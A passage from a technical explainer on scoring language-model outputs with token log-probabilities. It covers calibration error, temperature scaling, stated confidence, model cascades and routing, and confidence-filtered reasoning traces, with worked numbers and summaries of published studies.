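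A variant takes the difference between two log-probabilities, log P(yes) − log P(no). A difference of 1.39 means that "yes" is four times as likely as "no", which corresponds to a confidence of 0.8. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, used this score to test whether untrusted text in a prompt affects the actions that AI agents choose. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini about each of 120 proposed tools and settings, with three wordings of the question. They had to discard five of GPT-4o-mini's 360 results, all from the same wording, because "yes" or "no" was missing from the top-k list.

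Here a missing label is a more serious problem than in the multiple-choice example. If "yes" has a probability of 0.97, the last token on the list has 0.001, and "no" is missing, the difference between the two labels' log-probabilities is at least 6.9, with no upper limit. Discarding such results can also bias an average, since a label is most likely to be missing when the other has a very high probability.

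Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, instead count a label as zero if it is missing from the top-k list. They wanted to detect students who copy from AI assistants, so they had to know how often an assistant would pick a particular wrong answer. They add up the probabilities of every accepted spelling of that answer in the list. The total may be too low but never too high, which suits a user who needs a guaranteed minimum. The method requires an API that returns the original probabilities and doesn't rescale the listed ones to sum to 1.

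### Scoring whole answers and grading text

A user can score an answer with many tokens by multiplying their probabilities, but this penalises longer answers. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each have a combined probability of 0.36. Length normalisation corrects this by averaging the log-probabilities and exponentiating the result, which gives 0.95 in this example.

Length normalisation can hide the token that matters. Suppose an answer of 20 tokens contains a name with a probability of 0.3, and the other 19 tokens are filler with a probability of 0.99 each. The length-normalised score is 0.93, although the model was more likely than not to write a different name. The score is an average over tokens, not the probability of any event, so a user can at most use it to rank similar answers.

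Log-probabilities are also useful when a model grades text. A model that rates summaries from 1 to 5 tends to give many of them the same whole number. G-Eval (Liu et al., 2023) multiplies each possible rating by its probability and adds up the results. The table below shows three imaginary summaries.

| Summary | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Weighted mean | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
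| First | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 3.85 | 1.06 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 4.30 | 0.82 |
| Third | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 0.69 |

The most likely rating is 4 for both the first and second summaries, but their weighted means differ. Katz uses the entropy of the ratings to measure uncertainty and reports that it tended to distinguish ambiguous items from easier ones. But entropy ignores the order of the ratings. The third summary has the lowest entropy in the table even though its two possible ratings are as far apart as the scale allows. Variance takes this distance into account, and is 4.0 for the third summary and 0.5 for the first.

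A missing rating usually changes the weighted mean only slightly. If the API omitted the rating 1 for the first summary and the last listed token had a probability of 0.01, the true mean would be at most 0.03 lower.

### Expected calibration error

To check calibration, a user needs a set of questions with known answers. The user sorts the model's answers by confidence, divides them into bins and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

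$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. The example below has five bins of 20 answers each to true-or-false questions.

| Average confidence | Right answers out of 20 | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.67 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| 0.78 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
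| 0.91 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

The gaps sum to 0.50, so the ECE is 0.10. The model is overconfident in every bin, with an average confidence of 0.78 and an accuracy of 0.68.

A low ECE does not make a score useful. If 68 of 100 answers were right and a user assigned a confidence of 0.68 to all of them, the ECE would be zero, but the user could not tell from the score which answers to trust. Researchers therefore also report how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), reflects both calibration and separation.

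Small samples also inflate ECE. With only 20 answers in each bin, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance. A hundred questions can be enough to detect severe overconfidence, but not to determine whether one model is slightly better calibrated than another.

### Correcting overconfidence with a temperature

Temperature scaling corrects a model that is consistently overconfident. The user divides the log-probabilities of the answer labels by a temperature *T*, applies softmax and picks the *T* that gives the best fit on questions with known answers. With *T* = 2, the average confidences in the example become about 0.53, 0.59, 0.65, 0.76 and 0.91, and the ECE falls from 0.10 to about 0.01. The most likely label stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. The improvement would be smaller on new questions, since this *T* fits the same answers used to measure the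 improvement.

The user performs this calculation after the call, because the API's own temperature setting may not affect the log-probabilities it returns.

*Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) tested temperature scaling on two early language models, BERT and RoBERTa, in three tasks, including paraphrase detection. Temperature scaling reduced calibration error on text similar to the training data. For unfamiliar text, the paper instead recommends training with label smoothing, which gives the wrong labels a small target probability. A user of a commercial API can't retrain the model this way, so fitting a separate temperature for each kind of question is safer.

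### How post-training affects calibration

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained only to predict text, ranging from 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and calibration generally improved with size.

They then tested models that had undergone reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. These models looked badly overconfident, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three sets of questions. For a choice between two labels, that temperature lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.76. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that no temperature could fix.

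OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) described the same pattern, with good calibration before post-training and worse calibration after. Overconfidence still varied greatly between commercial models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55 per cent of the time.

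Nakkiran and colleagues, at Apple, provide broader and more recent evidence, although they measured confidence differently. They asked each model the same question 50 times at a temperature of 1, grouped the answers by meaning, usually using another model, and took the share of answers in the largest group as the confidence. They ran more than 650 tests on models of up to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions.

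Nearly all the models without post-training were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a sentence. Models with fewer than a billion parameters were as well calibrated as large ones. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, mostly because they were overconfident.

A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B suggests that preference training is responsible. The original model and a version trained to imitate example answers were both better calibrated than a version trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by the loss that each method minimises. Suppose a model has 0.7 confidence in its answers to a group of questions but is right only 60 per cent of the time. If it is trained to predict text, lowering those probabilities could reduce its loss, so training tends to remove the error. Preference training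 doesn't have this effect, because it rewards the preferred answer without requiring its probability to match a frequency.

The 2022 and 2025 results both suggest that users should not treat a post-trained model's raw log-probabilities as reliable measures of correctness. The log-probabilities can still be useful after a correction, but users can only find out how large the correction should be by testing the model on their own kind of question.

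### The difficulty with reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before its answer. By the time it reaches the final token, the chain has usually settled the result, and the model only has to copy it. Suppose a model's reasoning leads to 42 in 70 per cent of runs and to 40 in the other 30 per cent. The final token might have a probability of 0.99 in every run, whichever number it is. The probability that matters is an average over all the chains *c* that the model could write:

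$$P(\text{answer}) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{answer}\mid c)$$

A top-k list at the final token gives only the probabilities of possible answers given the one chain of reasoning that the model wrote. The uncertainty is in the earlier tokens, where the chains diverge.

This argument is convincing, but its experimental support is indirect. A direct test would compare the final token's probability with the share of correct answers across many chain-of-thought solutions. Nakkiran and colleagues instead measured how often separate runs agreed. They found that chains of thought worsened calibration in mathematics even in models without post-training, making them underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but many individual runs ended in other answers, so agreement between runs was much lower than the accuracy of the most common answer.

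They attribute this to the model's inability to determine its final answer before it has done the reasoning. To test the explanation, they trained a small add-on for Qwen models of several sizes to predict, from the question alone, how often the model would reach each answer. Calibration was good where the add-on succeeded and poor where it failed.

A confidence near 1 at the final token could look well calibrated on easy problems, where a strong model is nearly always right, but it would be useless for finding the few mistakes. On hard problems, the same confidence would be far too high.

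A user can avoid the copying problem by asking for P(True) in a new call. Kadavath and colleagues did this with complete solutions to mathematics and programming problems. For their largest model, solutions with a P(True) above 0.5 were generally much more likely to be right than the rest. The judging model must answer immediately, because if it writes a chain of thought first, its "True" or "False" may again copy a conclusion it has already reached.

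### Asking the same question many times

Repeated sampling needs only text. If an answer has a true probability of *p* and the user sends the prompt *n* times, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At *p* = 0.8, the standard error is 0.057 with the 50 samples that Nakkiran and colleagues used, and 0.04 with 100. Reducing it to 0.01 takes 1,600 samples, because halving the error requires four times as many. For grading, the standard error of the average rating is the standard deviation of the ratings divided by the square root of *n*. Estimating the first summary's mean of 3.85 to within a standard error of 0.05 would take about 210 calls, whereas a top-k list needs only one.

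Repeated sampling is least efficient for showing that an answer's probability is close to 1. Braun and colleagues sent each question to an assistant 30 times and calculated a lower bound on the probability of an answer, with 95 per cent confidence. To establish that the assistant gives an answer at least 80 per cent of the time, the answer had to appear in at least 28 of the 30 calls. Even 30 matching answers give a lower bound of only 90 per cent. A bound of 95 per cent requires 60 matching answers in 60 calls, and 99 per cent requires 300 in 300.

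They also give a formula for APIs that return log-probabilities, which averages the probabilities reported in *K* calls and subtracts a safety margin (0.22 for 30 calls). If all 30 calls report 0.98 for an answer, the formula gives a minimum of 0.76, which is lower than the 0.90 from counting 30 matching answers. The margin is this large because the formula makes no assumption about how much the reported probabilities vary. In practice, they vary much less than yes-or-no outcomes do, so a user who wants a good estimate rather than a guarantee needs far fewer reported probabilities than samples.

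The temperature has to be 1 for the counts to reflect the model's own distribution. At a temperature of 0.5, if there are only two possible answers, one with a probability of 0.8 would appear 94 per cent of the time. Braun and colleagues add that users must repeat the measurement whenever the provider changes the model or its settings.

For a reasoning model, sampling can measure how often different chains of thought reach the same answer, which the final token's log-probability can't. But each sample requires generating a whole chain, so if an answer takes 2,000 tokens, 100 samples take 200,000. The samples can also agree on a wrong answer if the model always makes the same mistake.

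### Asking the model to state its confidence

A cheaper substitute is to have the model write its confidence as a number. Early results were mixed. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) cites *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) as evidence that stated confidence can help identify correct answers. It also cites Xiong et al. (2024), who found systematic overconfidence, and Dai and Wang (2026), who showed that the numbers cluster on a few round values. Researchers who used models as graders generally recommended log-probabilities.

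In a September 2026 paper, Hsiao argues that this advice is out of date for the newest commercial models. The main experiment used 2,700 examples from AggreFact, a collection of tests in which the grader decides whether a source text supports a claim. Ten models answered "True" or "False" and gave a confidence from 0 to 100.

The basic prompt explained what each range of confidence meant. The full prompt also warned that the model had been "consistently overconfident in past evaluations", especially when answering "False", and instructed it to argue for "True", then for "False", before deciding. Everything took place in one call.

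Results in the table are percentages. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on true claims and accuracy on false claims. Calibration error is ECE with equal numbers of answers in each bin.

| Model | Balanced accuracy, basic prompt | Balanced accuracy, full prompt | Calibration error, basic prompt | Calibration error, warning only | Calibration error, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
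| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 80.2 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| o1 | 80.6 | 79.2 | 11.0 | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.7 | 79.3 | 11.2 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81.3 | 80.1 | 8.4 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.7 | 78.0 | 17.7 | 12.9 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.4 | 83.0 | 9.7 | 5.8 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.3 | 81.9 | 12.7 | 7.1 | 9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.9 | 82.0 | 9.1 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5 | 82.7 | 10.2 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
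| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3 | 83.0 | 13.1 | 11.9 | 11.2 |

The full prompt reduced calibration error for every model. It lowered average balanced accuracy by 1.8 points for the five older models and raised it by 0.7 points for the five newer ones. Hsiao calls the groups pre-2025 and post-2025, although the older group includes Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in June 2025.

The warning alone produced almost all of the improvement in calibration. Adding the debate made calibration significantly worse for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but it raised the accuracy of the newer models and generally kept their scores spread over the scale. The warning presumably works much like a temperature above 1, by pulling extreme scores towards the middle. A user might therefore get a similar result by using questions with known answers to correct the basic scores, which Hsiao did not try. The warning could make calibration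 worse for a model that was already underconfident.

Newer models were not better calibrated than older ones. With the full prompt, the average calibration error was 7.9 per cent for the newer group and 6.7 per cent for the older. Hsiao reports that the newer models improved instead in their ability to follow a more complicated prompt without losing accuracy.

When Hsiao replaced the debate with free-form reasoning, the scores became significantly more concentrated for eight of the ten models than with the warning alone. Hsiao attributes this to such reasoning building a case for one side. Average calibration error barely changed, though, so the more concentrated scores were not clearly less reliable. The models wrote these scores as text, and token probabilities might behave differently.

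### Stated confidence compared with log-probabilities

Hsiao compared stated confidence with G-Eval on four models that return log-probabilities (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). The models graded news summaries for consistency, coherence and relevance, and Hsiao measured how closely their rankings matched those of human experts. With stated confidence, the match improved with each successive model, while with G-Eval it fluctuated. On the qualities that the experts disagreed about most, the match weakened less with stated confidence for the two GPT-5 models, but less with G-Eval for the two older ones.

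This is weaker evidence than the paper's conclusion suggests. It comes from four models by one company, and each model's sensitivity to disagreement is estimated from only three qualities. The full prompt also lets a model write out its arguments, whereas G-Eval asks only for a rating. This difference can't fully explain the result, because stated confidence also improved steadily with the basic prompt. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five tokens per position, so on a five-point scale any stray token in the list displaces a rating.

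Hsiao doesn't report the calibration error of log-probabilities, so the paper doesn't show that stated confidence is better calibrated. It also excludes mathematics and programming. The results concern a model's judgement of someone else's text and may not apply to its confidence in its own solutions.

Researchers also disagree about what stated confidence measures. Katz argues that token probabilities have a theoretical advantage because they come directly from the model's distribution, while a stated number depends on how accurately the model can report it. Hsiao cites work by Kumaran and colleagues (2026) on open-weight models suggesting that stated confidence contains information about an answer's quality that token probabilities don't. Both could be right, since stated confidence may contain more information and still be on the wrong scale. Ranking answers requires only the information,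 but a rule such as "accept anything above 0.9" also requires the right scale, which a user has to check against known answers.

### Scoring with an open-weight model

A user can also give the finished answer to an open-weight model and read P(True) from its full distribution. This requires one short call to a model the user controls, and no provider can withdraw the option.

There is little evidence that an open model can reliably check a commercial model's answers. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could more easily sort right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them. A user who checks a leading commercial model with an open one will often have the harder task of using a smaller model to judge a larger model's answers.

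Liao and colleagues' results suggest that one model's scores may not carry over to another. They used open-weight models to pick 60 cases in which untrusted text strongly influenced the scores and 60 in which it had a weak influence. They then removed the text and measured the change in log P(yes) − log P(no). For GPT-4o-mini, the average change was 3.69 in the strong group and 2.98 in the weak group, as expected. For GPT-4o, it was 1.41 and 1.45, so the open models' scores did not predict where GPT-4o would be sensitive. The test measured sensitivity to text, not correctness, but it is a reason to treat an open model's score as a second opinion on the answer rather than an estimate of the commercial model's confidence.

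### What has no good substitute

Without log-probabilities, users can still grade text, choose between labels and flag doubtful answers. Asking the model to state its confidence does this in one call with a slightly longer output, provided the user has enough known answers to check the confidence scale. Sampling needs no such check to estimate how often the model gives an answer, but the repeated calls cost more. Sorting a million headlines with Braun and colleagues' procedure would take 30 million calls instead of one million. Many developers would probably sample only the doubtful cases, but they would need a cheaper score to find them.

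Token probabilities have no practical substitute for some other uses, such as distinguishing a probability of 0.99 from 0.999, which matters when a developer wants an error rate below one in a hundred. Stated confidence scores are too coarse for this, and sampling takes hundreds of calls per question.

Without token probabilities, the probability of a particular text can be estimated by sampling, but this takes many calls if the text is unlikely. For example, text-davinci-003 assigned the rest of the sentence "Is this a bug?" a probability of about 1 in 28,000. Estimating that from samples with a relative standard error of 10% would take about 2.8 million calls. An open-weight model can score the sentence in one pass, but this gives its own probability, not the commercial model's.

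## Routing queries and selecting answers by confidence

A developer can use confidence scores to decide which queries need an expensive model. A cheap model answers every query first, and only those with low-confidence answers go on to the expensive one. Similar scores can help choose among many answers that one model gives to the same question. The score doesn't have to be a calibrated probability for either purpose, as long as it tends to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

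### What a cascade costs

In a cascade, the program first sends each query to a cheap model and combines the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens into one score. If the score reaches a threshold, the program returns the cheap model's answer. Otherwise, it sends the query to a more expensive model and returns that model's answer.

The cheap model runs on every query, so the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + r\,c_2$$

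where *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are the costs of the cheap and the dear model and *r* is the share of queries that the program escalates. Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, use this formula. With costs of 1 and 10 and 30 per cent of queries escalated, the average is 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4. At 90 per cent it is 10, the same as sending everything straight to the dear model. If the dear model costs only twice as much as the cheap one, the saving disappears at 50 per cent.

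Escalation improves an answer only if the cheap model was wrong and the expensive one is right. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested the 1-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of the open-weight model Gemma 3 on 250 GSM8K problems. The large model alone was right on 20.0 per cent of the problems, the small model alone was right on 8.8 per cent, and both failed on 42.8 per cent, where escalating wastes money. The large model solved 48.4 per cent in total, but a perfect escalation rule would have solved 57.2 per cent, so a cascade can be more accurate than its expensive model.

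### Choosing the threshold

To choose a threshold, the developer runs both models on questions with known answers and records the cheap model's score on each question. The table gives hypothetical results for 1,000 questions.

| Cheap model's score | Questions | Cheap model right | Dear model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 200 | 120 | 160 |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 300 | 255 | 270 |
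| Above 0.95 | 400 | 388 | 380 |

With costs of 1 and 10, these results give the following options.

| Rule | Escalated | Average cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | – | 1 | 79.3% |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 10% | 2 | 83.3% |
| Threshold of 0.8 | 30% | 4 | 87.3% |
| Threshold of 0.95 | 60% | 7 | 88.8% |
| Dear model alone | – | 10 | 88.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 costs 50 units per additional right answer. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 costs 200 units per additional right answer, so most developers would probably stop at 0.8.

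The developer should then test the threshold on other questions, because it can fit the first set by luck. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) chose models and thresholds on half of the questions in five benchmarks and tested them on the other half. Allowing cascades of three to five models could never lower accuracy on the first half. On the second half, it did not improve on two-model cascades in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the average gain never exceeded 0.43 points.

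Even a well-tested threshold can work badly if the queries change. If users start asking harder questions and the share that scores below 0.8 rises from 30 to 60 per cent, the average cost rises from 4 to 7. The problem is worse if the cheap model gives wrong answers to the new questions with high confidence, because the program then accepts those answers and the average cost doesn't change.

How well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones can differ a great deal between two kinds of arithmetic. Pishehvar and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a less confident score than a randomly chosen right one, which is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. The mean log-probability of a small Gemma model's answer had an AUROC of 0.65 on GSM8K but only 0.43 on 96 artificial sums. Wrong answers to the sums tended to have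 slightly higher scores than right ones, though the sample is too small to rule out a true AUROC of 0.5. They didn't test a threshold from one set on the other, but one tuned on GSM8K would have done little to separate right answers from wrong ones on the sums.

Some methods, including those in *Reliable LLM-Based Edge-Cloud-Expert Cascades for Telecom Knowledge Systems* (2025) and *RouteNLP* (2026), attach statistical guarantees to the threshold. These guarantees generally assume that new queries resemble the old ones. A simpler precaution is to send a few randomly chosen accepted queries to the expensive model and track how often the two models disagree. If 30 per cent of queries are escalated, checking 2 per cent of the accepted ones would raise the average cost from 4 to 4.14.

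### From many token probabilities to one score

If an answer has several tokens, the program has to combine their log-probabilities into one score. The sum penalises long answers, and the mean can hide one low-probability token. The table compares the sum, the mean and the lowest token probability for three hypothetical answers.

| Answer | Token probabilities | Sum of logs | Mean of logs | Lowest probability |
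|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and sound | 40 at 0.95 | −2.05 | −0.051 | 0.95 |
| Long, one doubtful token | 39 at 0.99, one at 0.20 | −2.00 | −0.050 | 0.20 |
| Short, one doubtful token | 3 at 0.95, one at 0.40 | −1.07 | −0.268 | 0.40 |

A threshold of −1.5 on the sum would escalate both long answers and accept the doubtful short one. A threshold of −0.1 on the mean would escalate only the short answer. Only the lowest probability separates the sound answer from the other two.

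Gupta and colleagues at Google found both biases in French-to-English translations by FLAN-T5, an older family of open-weight models. Routing by the sum mostly escalated long outputs, while routing by the mean mostly escalated short ones. Length was relevant because the longest translations often contained repeated text, but the sum gave it too much weight.

Gupta and colleagues proposed using quantiles of a small model's token log-probabilities to decide when to send a query to a larger model. The 0 quantile is the lowest value in the answer, and it detected repetitions and unknown characters. The 0.8 quantile is the value that 80 per cent of the tokens fall below. FLAN-T5 usually gave higher probabilities to later tokens in a sentence, so this quantile tended to pick out short, uncertain outputs. No single quantile was best on every task, so they trained a small neural network to combine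 the quantiles, the sum and the mean. For tasks with right and wrong answers, they trained it to predict whether the large model was right and the small one wrong.

They plotted quality against the share of queries escalated and measured the area under the curve. The table shows the percentage by which this area exceeded that of random escalation, for a cascade from FLAN-T5 Base to FLAN-T5 Large.

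| Task | Sum | Mean | Lowest token | 0.8 quantile | Trained rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence imply another? (MNLI) | −2.6 | −0.3 | −2.0 | +7.3 | +10.4 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | −13.1 | +3.6 | −13.1 | +2.4 | +15.5 |
| French-to-English translation | +2.8 | −1.0 | +2.8 | +2.2 | +3.0 |
| Questions in Swahili (TyDiQA) | +9.7 | −5.2 | +7.1 | −9.7 | +5.2 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative (IMDb) | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 |

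The trained rule was best or tied for best on 10 of the 17 datasets. Gupta and colleagues call its losses on the others minimal, but that understates the loss on the Swahili questions, where the plain sum gained almost twice as much. The rule needs only the log-probability of each token the model wrote, so an API could support it without returning the top-k alternatives.

Bouchard's results suggest that the choice of formula matters less for newer models. He used eight models, from Llama 3.1-8B to GPT-4o, and compared the best two-model cascade with the best single model at the same budget. The table shows the average accuracy gain, in points, for four of his nine scores. He trained the last two scores to predict how much escalation would help.

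| Benchmark | Length-normalised probability | Lowest token probability | Trained on token probabilities | Trained on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 3.9 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 2.8 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 7.7 | 7.1 | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 6.6 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 7.3 |

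A rule trained on token probabilities, the closest equivalent to Gupta and colleagues' rule, beat the simple length-normalised score by at most 0.6 points. All the gains are modest, partly because a score can reflect how hard a question is for every model, in which case the cascade sends the expensive model many questions that both models get wrong. When Bouchard simulated scores that had the same AUROC for predicting the cheap model's correctness but depended more on shared difficulty, the cascades gained less on every benchmark.

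### Routers that need no log-probabilities

The score in the last column of Bouchard's table uses only text. He turned each prompt and answer into a list of numbers with a standard embedding model, then trained a regression on them to predict how much escalation would help. This score was the best of the four on three benchmarks, so a developer without log-probabilities may lose little. Training it requires graded answers from both models, whereas length-normalised probability needs them only to set the threshold. When Bouchard trained the same kind of score to predict whether the cheap model was right, it did worse than length-normalised probability on all five benchmarks.

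A trained router can also choose a model from the question alone. Only one model then runs per query, so sending 30 per cent of queries to the expensive model costs 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7 instead of 4. The saving is small, and the router cannot use any information from the cheap model's answer.

Recent evaluations of routers are discouraging. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten methods on more than 400,000 records from 33 models and 21 datasets. Most performed about equally well, and several recent ones, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. All performed far worse than a perfect router would, mainly because they failed to pick the right model when only one could answer the question. *Routing Beyond Task Categories* (2026), a smaller study, found small and uncertain gains both from routing on a question's meaning and from escalating after seeing the cheap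 model's output.

The third option is to ask the small model several times and escalate when its answers disagree. Pishehvar and colleagues drew ten answers per question, grouped them by meaning and computed the entropy of the groups. On GSM8K, this entropy detected the small model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for mean log-probability. When they escalated 56 per cent of the questions using entropy, the cascade solved 52.8 per cent, compared with 43.5 per cent when they escalated the same number at random.

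This comparison puts log-probabilities at a disadvantage. The mean covered every token of the model's written working, so the few tokens that determined the answer had very little effect on it. Pishehvar and colleagues suggest that harder math problems may even raise the mean, because they lead to longer working full of predictable words. They also cite research by Soiffer and colleagues in which token probabilities did better than agreement on short factual questions.

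Sampling also uses up much of the saving. If the large model costs 12 times as much as the small one, drawing ten samples and escalating 56 per cent of questions costs 10 + 0.56 × 12, or 16.7 units per question, compared with 12 for the large model alone. Drawing *k* samples and escalating a fraction *r* of questions lowers the total cost only if the large model costs more than *k*/(1 − *r*) times as much as the small one. With five samples, the cheapest successful setting, which combined agreement with token log-probabilities, cost 9.8 units and solved 50.8 per cent of the problems, compared with 48.4 per cent for the large model alone.

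Pishehvar and colleagues also show that a router can easily look better than it is. On the artificial sums, agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.83 in one run and 0.87 in another. A rule that called no model and only multiplied the number of digits by the number of operations in the question scored 0.84 and 0.83.

### Which model has to expose its probabilities

Only the model whose answer the program scores has to return log-probabilities. A developer can put an open-weight model first, compute any score from its full distribution, and send queries with doubtful answers to a closed model that returns only text. The last model in a cascade needs no score because the program accepts whatever it answers. To train a rule like that of Gupta and colleagues, the only thing the developer needs from the closed model is its answers to the training questions. Their most accurate variant also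 uses the large model's internal values, so it wouldn't work with a closed model.

A provider that withdraws log-probabilities from its best model therefore does little harm to cascades that end with that model. If the provider's cheap model lacks them too, developers who want to start a cascade with it must use a text-based score or switch to an open-weight model, which they have to run themselves or rent.

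### Choosing among many reasoning traces

Developers can also improve accuracy by asking one reasoning model the same question many times and taking the most common answer, but this takes a lot of computation. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, generated 323 million tokens to produce 512 chains of thought, or traces, for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepConf, which uses top-k log-probabilities to drop weak traces or stop them early.

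DeepConf first computes a confidence for each position in a trace, which is the average log-probability of the top *k* tokens with the sign reversed:

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P_i(j)$$

A higher value means more certainty, because when one token has most of the probability, the others have tiny probabilities and very negative logarithms. With a four-token vocabulary and *k* = 4, equal probabilities of 0.25 give a confidence of 1.39. The distribution in the "sky" example gives 1.94, and the sharper version at a temperature of 0.5 gives 3.15. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reports that the original implementation uses 20 tokens.

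The method then averages this confidence over a sliding window, usually of 2,048 tokens. A trace's score can be its lowest window average, the mean of the lowest 10 per cent of its window averages, or the average over its last 2,048 tokens. Fu and colleagues prefer these to an average over the whole trace, which can hide a stretch where the reasoning breaks down. They observed that confidence drops sharply around phrases such as "wait" and "think again".

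In the offline version, the model finishes all the traces. DeepConf then keeps the top 10 or 90 per cent of them by score and weights each remaining vote by its confidence. This can improve accuracy but saves no tokens.

The online version starts with 16 complete traces and uses their scores to set a threshold. It then generates more traces one at a time and stops any whose score in a window falls below the threshold. The aggressive setting is meant to keep the top 10 per cent of traces, and the cautious setting the top 90 per cent. Generation ends when one answer has at least 95 per cent of the weighted vote or the number of traces reaches a limit, such as 512.

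### Accuracy and savings

The table compares the aggressive settings with ordinary majority voting over 512 traces. BRUMO and HMMT are also mathematics competitions. The offline column scores each trace on its last 2,048 tokens, and the online columns score each trace on its lowest window.

| Model and competition | One trace | Majority vote | DeepConf offline | DeepConf online | Tokens saved online |
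|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% | 97.9% | 84.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% | 92.0% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% | 77.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 71.7% | 80.1% | 80.2% | 80.2% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO 2025 | 78.0% | 93.3% | 91.2% | 92.4% | 55.7% |

The paper's abstract reports the 99.9 per cent accuracy and the 84.7 per cent token saving in one sentence, but they come from different versions of the method. The version that saved 84.7 per cent of the tokens was 97.9 per cent accurate. With 30 problems, the rise from 97.0 to 99.9 per cent amounts to about one more problem solved. Across 23 combinations of model and test, the offline version that reached 99.9 per cent averaged 84.5 per cent, compared with 83.0 per cent for majority voting.

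The improvement comes almost entirely from dropping traces. Weighting all 512 votes by average confidence left the overall average accuracy at 83.0 per cent. Dropping 90 per cent of the traces is risky, because a model can be most confident when it is wrong. Doing so by the lowest-window score raised accuracy in 12 of 20 cases and lowered it in eight, with changes from −4.7 to +9.4 points. The cautious setting never lowered accuracy by more than about 0.2 points, but it raised it by only 0.17 points on average.

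The main baseline always generates all 512 traces, so the savings overstate the contribution of the log-probabilities. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, the full vote took 200 million tokens. Stopping weak traces reduced this to 194 million in the cautious setting and 140 million in the aggressive one. Ending generation once the votes agreed reduced the totals further, to 88 million and 66 million, without changing accuracy. A user could apply a similar rule to plain vote counts, without log-probabilities, but Fu and colleagues don't report that baseline. Confidence contributed more for DeepSeek-8B, where stopping weak traces alone saved 52 to 57 per cent of tokens in the aggressive setting.

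### Later tests of the method

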